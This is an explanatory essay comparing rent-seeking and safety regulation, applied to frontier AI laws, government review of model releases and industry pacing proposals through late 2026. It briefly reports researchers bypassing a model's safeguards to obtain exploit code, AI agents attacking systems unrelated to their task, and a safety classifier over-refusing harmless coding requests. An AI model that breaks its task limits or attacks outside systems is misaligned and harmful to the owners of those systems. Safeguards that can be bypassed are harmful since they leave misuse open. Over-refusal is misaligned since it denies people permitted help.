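# Rent-seeking regulation, safety regulation and the pace of advanced AI

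## What separates rent-seeking regulation from safety regulation?

Regulation is a government's use of binding rules to limit what people and firms may make, sell or do. Governments regulate food, medicines, banks and aircraft, and they have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills that American state legislators introduced within a year.

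A rent-seeking regulation mainly protects a particular group's income from competition. A safety regulation mainly reduces harm to users or third parties, at some cost to producers. Both can raise prices and slow a technology, and supporters defend both as protection of the public. A single rule can also protect incomes and reduce harm, which is most of the reason the two types are hard to separate.

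### Rents and the contest for them

Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* defines an economic rent as what producers get minus the least for which they would have been willing to produce. Econlib's *Rent-Seek and You Will Find* gives the example of a baseball player who earns $25 million a year. Most of his salary is rent, because he would earn far less as a banker or a waiter. This rent does no harm, since the hope of such a salary encourages people to become good at baseball. But when a law creates rent by keeping competitors out, the hope of getting it draws effort into politics. That effort is rent-seeking, which the economist Robert Tollison defined as "the expenditure of scarce resources to capture an artificially created transfer".

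The idea of rent-seeking came out of a puzzle about monopoly. Economists in the 1950s counted only the purchases that customers gave up because of the higher price as monopoly's social cost. They left out the extra money that the remaining customers paid, because it was a transfer from customers to the monopolist. Measured this way, the cost of monopoly was tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States of 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product.

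Gordon Tullock argued in a 1967 article that firms spend money to become monopolists. Suppose a firm would earn $100 of monopoly profit if its rivals left the industry, and can force them out by spending $99. It spends the $99 and is left with a profit of $1. A statistician looking for monopoly profits would find almost nothing, even though the firm has used up $99 worth of work that could have produced something. Tullock compared this with theft. Stealing a television only moves it from one house to another, but burglars also spend money on tools, and householders spend money on locks.

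Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied countries that limited imports by licence. A licence let its holder buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price, so firms competed for licences. Some officials allotted them in proportion to factory capacity, which led firms to build capacity they had no use for. When officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes.

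In Krueger's model, workers leave farming to compete for licences until the average income of traders and licence-seekers together falls to the farm wage, *w*. If *T* people trade and *R* people seek licences without result, the trade brings in *w*(*T* + *R*), though the trading alone needed only *wT*. The difference, *wR*, is the rent. It also measures the waste, because the *R* workers would have produced that much on the farms (a little less, if each extra farmhand adds less than the one before). Krueger put rents in India in 1964 at 7.3 per cent of national income, and rents from import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 at about 15 per cent of national product.

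These are rough figures, and they measure waste only if people compete for the whole rent, as Krueger acknowledged. Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974) made the same assumption, that firms keep spending until the last dollar spent raises the expected value of the monopoly by exactly a dollar. On that basis, it estimated that federal control of American airlines, which had raised fares by some 66 per cent, cost society about a fifth of the industry's revenue. A group that spends less to obtain its privilege wastes less and keeps more of the rent, but customers pay the same price either way.

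### Public interest and capture

An older and more charitable account of regulation is that rules can give buyers and sellers a reason to consider harms they would otherwise have little reason to take into account. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual grounds for such rules. One is the externality, a cost that falls on somebody outside the transaction. For example, a factory makes too much smoke because it does not pay the medical bills of the people who breathe it. Another is an information gap, where the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. A third is systemic risk, as when the failure of one bank drags down others. Carvão and colleagues find the same conditions in AI, where a developer's incentives may not cover the wider costs to society.

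Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), thought this account mostly wrong. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. He named four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is usually not the most attractive of these, because a subsidy draws in new firms that take a share of it, whereas control of entry keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

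Stigler's best case concerns a new technology. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, the incumbents (firms already established in a market). Every state limited the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for that difference. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks threatened short hauls most) and where roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But heavy trucks do break up poor roads, so the public-interest account would also predict the link with road quality.

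Economists now use the term regulatory capture when an industry steers its regulator, or a law, towards its own interest and away from the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss add that the steering must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself", a condition quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. A rule that merely happens to suit large firms therefore does not qualify. Capture can also make rules too weak. Carpenter and Moss include among their collected charges of capture a columnist's claim that the American regulator of offshore drilling was a rubber stamp for BP before the Gulf oil spill of 2010.

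A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket on Stigler's article lists his claim that capture happens "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses, as an overclaim. Moss and Carpenter, reviewing later evidence, conclude that capture is not absolute and takes more than one form. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter places capture on a scale from weak to strong. He proposes measuring it against the purposes the legislature wrote into the statute, because people don't agree on what the public interest is. This measure is practical, but it would miss cases where an industry had got its wishes written into the statute itself.

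Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, holds that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. His examples include the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but whose cost led many smaller banks to leave the business.

### Why a few well-organised firms can beat the public

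If such rules cost the public more than they bring the industry, voters ought to reject them. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains part of the reason they don't. People who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, because each of them gains from a success whether or not they helped. Small groups can overcome this because each member's share of the gain is large enough to be worth some work. Large groups generally need compulsion or a separate reward for joining.

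By Stigler's figure, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more. Across a population of roughly 200 million, that was about $25 a person, too little to justify spending a week lobbying in Washington. A refiner gained enough from the same quotas to justify a permanent lobbying office. Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that the compact group of producers will usually win (ProMarket, 2021). A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries antagonises all ten without gaining the support of any organised group.

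Professions and trade unions seem to be exceptions to the tendency for large groups to organise poorly. Olson argued that their lobbying is a by-product of the services they offer only to members. People join for those services, and their dues also pay for lobbying. Stigler remarked that nobody had tested this explanation.

R Street notes that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the AI market cannot lobby for access to it. Critics of regulation less often mention that the future victims of an accident cannot lobby either. Olson's logic therefore gives reason to expect too little safety regulation as well as too much protection of incumbents.

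### Bootleggers and Baptists

Large publics do sometimes get the rules they want, and the economist Bruce Yandle noticed that some in industry were helping them. He joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review costly federal regulations, and expected industry to be grateful. Instead, he recounts in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

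Yandle's explanation starts with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws remove legal competition one day a week. The Baptists make a public argument that no bootlegger could make, and the bootleggers give politicians money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the two groups disagree over details. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban that actually stopped people drinking on Sundays would ruin them.

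Yandle's main example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. Interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states also welcomed it, because it took away the main advantage of low-sulphur coal from the West. Yandle drew some warning signs of rent-seeking from cases like this: exemptions for existing producers ("grandfather clauses"), stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result.

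R Street applies Yandle's theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are sincere, and concludes that private standards and insurance would govern AI better than public rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also expects large technology companies to shape any AI-specific statute, and would rely on general law such as liability for harm. Both arguments show how such an alliance could form. Determining whether developers have in fact behaved this way requires evidence that Yandle's theory cannot provide.

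The theory does establish that the motives behind a rule are a poor guide to its effects. Seat-belt manufacturers profit from a seat-belt law, but the belts still save lives. A sincere campaigner can also win a law that protects only the firms already in the business.

### Three tests for a rule

A regulation's effects are a better guide to which kind it is, and three questions cover most of them: who pays for it, who it protects from competition, and whether it reduces harm.

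In a hypothetical state, fitters check 200,000 household boilers a year at $60 each, and faulty boilers poison 30 people a year. The legislature passes a licensing law that requires new fitters to complete a year-long course but exempts those already working. Fewer people enter the trade, the price of a check rises to $80, and the number of checks falls to 180,000 a year.

Households pay an extra $20 on each of 180,000 checks, or $3.6 million a year. The working fitters' costs have not changed, so all of that money is rent to them. Another 20,000 households now go without a check.

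The regulation shielded existing fitters from new competitors. Their association could rationally have spent up to $3.6 million for each year of that protection, by the same reasoning as Tullock's $99 example.

*Does harm fall?* It probably won't for a long time, because the exemption leaves every existing fitter in place, including the careless ones. It may even rise because of the 20,000 unchecked boilers. Yandle describes a similar real case. Regulators required catalytic converters in cars to cut emissions, but the converters needed unleaded petrol, which was more expensive. Drivers who used leaded petrol to save money ruined the converters and produced more pollution than slightly modified engines would have.

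Suppose the law instead requires every fitter, old or new, to pass a two-day test in finding leaks. The price goes to $64, just enough to cover the added cost of the test, checks drop to 196,000, and poisonings fall from 30 to 12. Households pay about $784,000 more, or about $44,000 for each poisoning avoided. Nobody collects a rent, and anyone competent can enter the trade. This is a safety regulation, and most people would think it a good one.

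Real rules tend to fall between these two. Suppose the year-long course applied to everybody and brought poisonings down to 11. The rule would pass the test of reducing harm, but the two-day course had already achieved nearly all of that reduction. Most of the extra expense would therefore go toward shielding incumbents from competition. A rule should be compared with the cheapest rule that would do the same job, as well as with no rule at all.

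The question about harm is much harder to answer for AI rules. The invented state could count poisonings before and after its rule took effect. Some of the harms that AI rules are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so if no catastrophe occurs, the record doesn't show whether the rule prevented one. It is still possible to observe who pays and who gains protection, so critics of an AI rule will usually have firmer numbers than its defenders, whichever side is right.

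### Where rules can slow AI

Rules can slow AI at four points. The earliest is training, when a developer builds a model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips. R Street describes bills in the US Congress that would let the government seize the assets of companies it believes are developing superintelligent AI. Rules can also limit construction of the data centres that house the chips, and R Street reports calls for a nationwide pause on building them. Governments can control release, for instance through approval regulation, which bars anyone from selling or using a product until a regulator has judged the evidence for it. Finally, rules can restrict the use of AI in particular occupations, as when the law reserves a task for licensed professionals.

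These points differ in what they slow. Limits on training directly slow the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Occupational rules act almost entirely on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across the economy. Barring a hospital from using a diagnostic model does not stop a laboratory from training a better one. The truck limits of the 1930s worked in the same way, since they restricted what trucks could carry but left engineers free to improve the trucks. A pause on data centres slows both frontier development and diffusion, because the same buildings train models and run them for customers. Release rules mainly delay diffusion, and a developer may still use an unreleased model in its own research. They slow frontier development indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for the next model.

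Delaying a useful product also costs less than banning it. If software would save hospitals $1 billion a year, a two-year review costs about $2 billion in forgone savings, while a ban costs $1 billion every year it remains in force. But a long enough review can amount to a ban if the developer runs out of money or gives up.

A ban may only delay what it prohibits. Yandle thought protective rules were hard to repeal because the groups that fought for them keep defending them, but he listed several things that weaken such rules, including new technology. Microwave and satellite links did much to undermine AT&T's telephone monopoly. The airlines' protection lasted forty years, from 1938 until Congress deregulated them in 1978.

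## What do AI safety rules cost in money and time?

As of December 2026, no American or European law makes a developer wait before it trains or releases a frontier model. The laws in force mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents, which costs them some money but takes very little time. The main interruption of 2026 came when a US government department used its powers over exports. Waiting periods long enough to slow AI noticeably have only been proposed, although Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has voluntarily begun a short one.

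### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied to developers since 1 January 2026, though the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year have extra duties (Clifford Chance, *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency*, 2025).

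Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or materially modified model. A large developer must also publish a framework on how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must update it at least once a year, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations*. After a critical safety incident, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act explained 2026* puts the limit at 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

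None of this delays a release, since a developer can publish its report on launch day. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have cost much more. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to pay for an independent audit every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, so a developer that had spent $100 million on computing would have risked up to $10 million for the first and $30 million for each later one.

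California has since passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. One sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, whose audits a court may consider if someone later sues over harm. The other creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors embedded in the companies, and emergency shutdown. No California law currently sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

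New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. They must also report incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that complies in California should therefore be able to reuse much of the work elsewhere.

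Congress could still set these laws aside. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

### The European Union's rules

Steptoe considers the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the closest counterpart to SB 53. Those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

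The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need anyone's approval before release. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, a far heavier penalty than California's for rather similar duties.

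The Act's rules for high-risk systems require a check before sale, called a conformity assessment, which providers can often carry out themselves. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit, so they mainly affect diffusion. The EU has postponed them from their original start date of August 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 set final dates of December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

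### Review before release in Washington

The federal government has no comparable AI safety statute, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The public launch may come later.

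A May draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. AEI's *Can cybersecurity policy keep up with AI* notes that the order doesn't specify whether the 30 days are calendar days or business days. Thirty business days would be six weeks.

The order states that it must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

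Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June,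 and access returned the next day, nineteen days after the order.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the export controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls.

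Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales during the withdrawal. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, a share of its computing power, and staff to work alongside official testers. Before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving people from other teams.

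Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. By 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner, concludes from the two episodes that the review is "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October, also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and lists what outsiders still don't know about it, including which models it covers and who has seen the framework.

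OpenAI waited for a permission that no statute required, which is how approval regulation works in practice. But the only evidence is one withdrawal after release and one delay of twelve days. These cases show that the government can stop a launch, but give little indication of how often it will. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, and that the group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. This secrecy is a further burden, because a developer that hasn't seen the criteria can't plan a launch around them.

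The legal basis for the June order is also uncertain. Lawfare judged the export rules at least a plausible basis, while the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The Atlantic Council recommends that Congress require published criteria, a written finding of harm, and automatic expiry of emergency orders after thirty days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The thirty-day limit would not have shortened the nineteen-day shutdown, but a written finding might have, because Anthropic could have contested it.

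### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs concern the EU's high-risk rules. Renda and colleagues (2021) produced them in a study supporting the European Commission's assessment of the proposed Act. They listed the tasks the rules would create, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied those hours by wages. Their reference case was an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and robustness would add €29,277, or about 17 per cent. A company with no quality management system (a set of written procedures for checking its own work) would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

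In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) used figures like these to estimate that the Act would cost the whole economy €31 billion over five years. He also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. He was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology.

Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who co-wrote the original study, objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused their numbers. They said the 17 per cent applies only to a company that does none of the required work already, and most companies test and document their software to some extent anyway. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be between 5 and 15 per cent of the total. If a tenth of AI spending goes on high-risk systems and companies already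 do half the work, the extra cost falls from 17 per cent of all AI spending to less than 1 per cent. The half is only an illustration, and the true share surely varies between companies, but Mueller's total still looks far too high.

Neither side was estimating the cost of regulating a frontier model, because the duties for general-purpose models were added to the Act later. For *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would create for frontier developers. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. They are weak evidence, because no one timed a real compliance team and New York has since changed the bill, but they do give an order of magnitude. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year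 estimate comes to $562,000.

Training a frontier model costs far more than this paperwork. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027. Rinehart's highest figure is about 0.06 per cent of that. Even if it is ten times too low, the paperwork would cost a frontier developer about 0.6 per cent of one such training run, though the same sum would be a much greater burden for a small company. The large developers had also begun publishing safety frameworks before any law required them, so part of the cost isn't new.

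Most of the cost of a demanding rule would come from things other than hours of paperwork. These include the computing power spent on tests, the engineers moved from other projects, the harmless requests that a cautious classifier turns away and, above all, delay. If a developer has spent $1 billion on a model and pays 10 per cent a year for its capital, each month the model sits unused costs about $8 million in financing alone, fourteen times the $562,000. Lost sales could be much larger. If a better model will replace it after six months on the market, launching a month late loses a sixth of its selling time, unless the replacement is late as well.

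### What the companies propose

By autumn 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for rules that would slow their work. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Amodei wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that an extra year or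 two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that pacing did not mean halting training.

A White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the Accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. This second essay, from 30 November, also outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Under the law, as described in the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026), developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and developers could not train or deploy models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

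The newest proposed rule would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those 14 days, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules. An estimate of his plan's cost should therefore include possible damages as well as compliance costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's own idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

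Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different plan on the same day. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. OpenAI's plan has no fixed timetable, so a company might not have to stop at a limit at all if it has good evidence for its safeguards, but might wait for years if it doesn't.

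In December 2026 California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which also includes a waiting period. From April 2027 the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to frontier research and development. It would bar them from using a model to automate such research for a set period after the model's last change, though they could still sell it to customers during that period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who helped advise on the bill, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*.

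### How much a waiting period slows progress

A waiting period slows progress most if all work on the next generation of models stops during the wait. In that case, if a developer normally takes *T* months to produce a new generation and the wait lasts *d* months, each generation takes *T* + *d* months, and progress runs at *T*/(*T* + *d*) of its former pace.

If a developer produces a new generation every six months, adding a 60-day wait to each cycle slows it to 6/8, or 75 per cent, of its original pace. A 90-day wait slows it to 6/9, or 67 per cent. Over two years, the developer would produce three generations with the shorter wait and between two and three with the longer one, instead of four.

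In practice, research would continue during the wait. The speed limit keeps only the newest model out of capability research, so human researchers could still work with help from the previous model. Suppose they work at a fraction *f* of the speed they would reach with the new model. During the wait they complete *fd* months' worth of work, so a generation takes *T* + (1 − *f*)*d* months. If the new model would double the speed of research, *f* is one half, and a 90-day wait reduces the pace to 80 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if work stopped. The table gives the pace for a six-month generation, counted as 180 days.

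| Length of wait | All work stops | Work continues at half speed | Work continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| 30 days | 86% | 92% | 97% |
| 60 days | 75% | 86% | 94% |
| 90 days | 67% | 80% | 91% |

A developer can also use the wait for testing and security work it would have to do anyway, which reduces the loss further. So 75 and 67 per cent are the worst cases for a six-month cycle, and the real figures are probably well above them.

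The same wait would slow progress more if AI research sped up. If a new generation came every three months, a 90-day wait that stopped all work would halve the pace. And if each new model were a much better researcher than the last, *f* would be small, because working with the old one would mean giving up more. This is roughly how a speed limit on self-improvement is meant to work, slowing research only a little while AI contributes little to it, and more as AI takes it over.

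The effect of a delay depends heavily on which activity has to wait. The government's 30 days of early access delay sales, but the laboratory can keep working on the next generation. Under Amodei's proposal, customers get the model at once, and the laboratory's work waits 60 to 90 days. The formula also covers only waits of a fixed length. Amodei also proposes a power to block training or release until a model is safe enough. That power has no time limit, so a developer whose model kept failing its tests could lose far more than 90 days.

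### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it had to.

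On a six-month cycle, a six-week delay to one generation reduces its pace to at least 81 per cent of normal. Later generations return to the normal pace but arrive six weeks later than they would have. Over four generations, the average pace falls by about 5 per cent. A legal waiting period would apply to every generation, so its delays would add up.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. By his figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, if Chinese developers don't slow down too. Investors seemed unworried, as Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

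Anthropic may be giving up more through its other safety measures than through the six-week delay to a training run. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than a hundred others, including several of its most senior capability leads. The training delay happens once, but the capability teams will be short of those people for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

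## Do leading AI companies seek rules that keep rivals out?

Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their competitors have asked governments for rules that would bind the whole industry. Critics call this regulatory capture by companies that want to keep rivals out. No leading developer has yet obtained a rule that shut a competitor out of the market, so the dispute is mostly about motives and what the proposed rules would do. There is better evidence that AI companies lobby to weaken or prevent rules, and this lobbying tends to speed AI up.

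### How the charge developed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Licensing is still the kind of rule Stigler expected an established industry to want, because it controls who may enter. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to protect its lead, it would have had more use for it by then, since its competitors had come closer. But it might have dropped the request because the new administration was hostile to licensing.

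Critics had meanwhile begun to focus on Anthropic. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* against a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that such arguments from the head of an incumbent firm always deserve scepticism, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way.

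David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said damaged start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spared smaller developers. The point about customers only partly answers the charge, because Anthropic could want many start-ups to build products on Claude and still prefer that fewer companies train their own models.

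The argument intensified as Anthropic asked for stricter rules. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would again be accused of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In August, Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He expected models to wait in line for testing while Chinese developers carried on. Kahn (2026) objected in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. His example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

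Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei outlined a federal law on 30 November. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but wrote that businesses making small custom models could not. Whether he is right depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei described it as a law for companies at or near the frontier, which would leave out nearly all small custom models. Sacks's objection would be strong if Congress counted every customised copy of a frontier model as a new one.

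### The request for an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts condemn the plainest cases, such as price-fixing, without considering justifications. They judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, says the main question is whether a collaboration hurts consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly suppresses innovation by design. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

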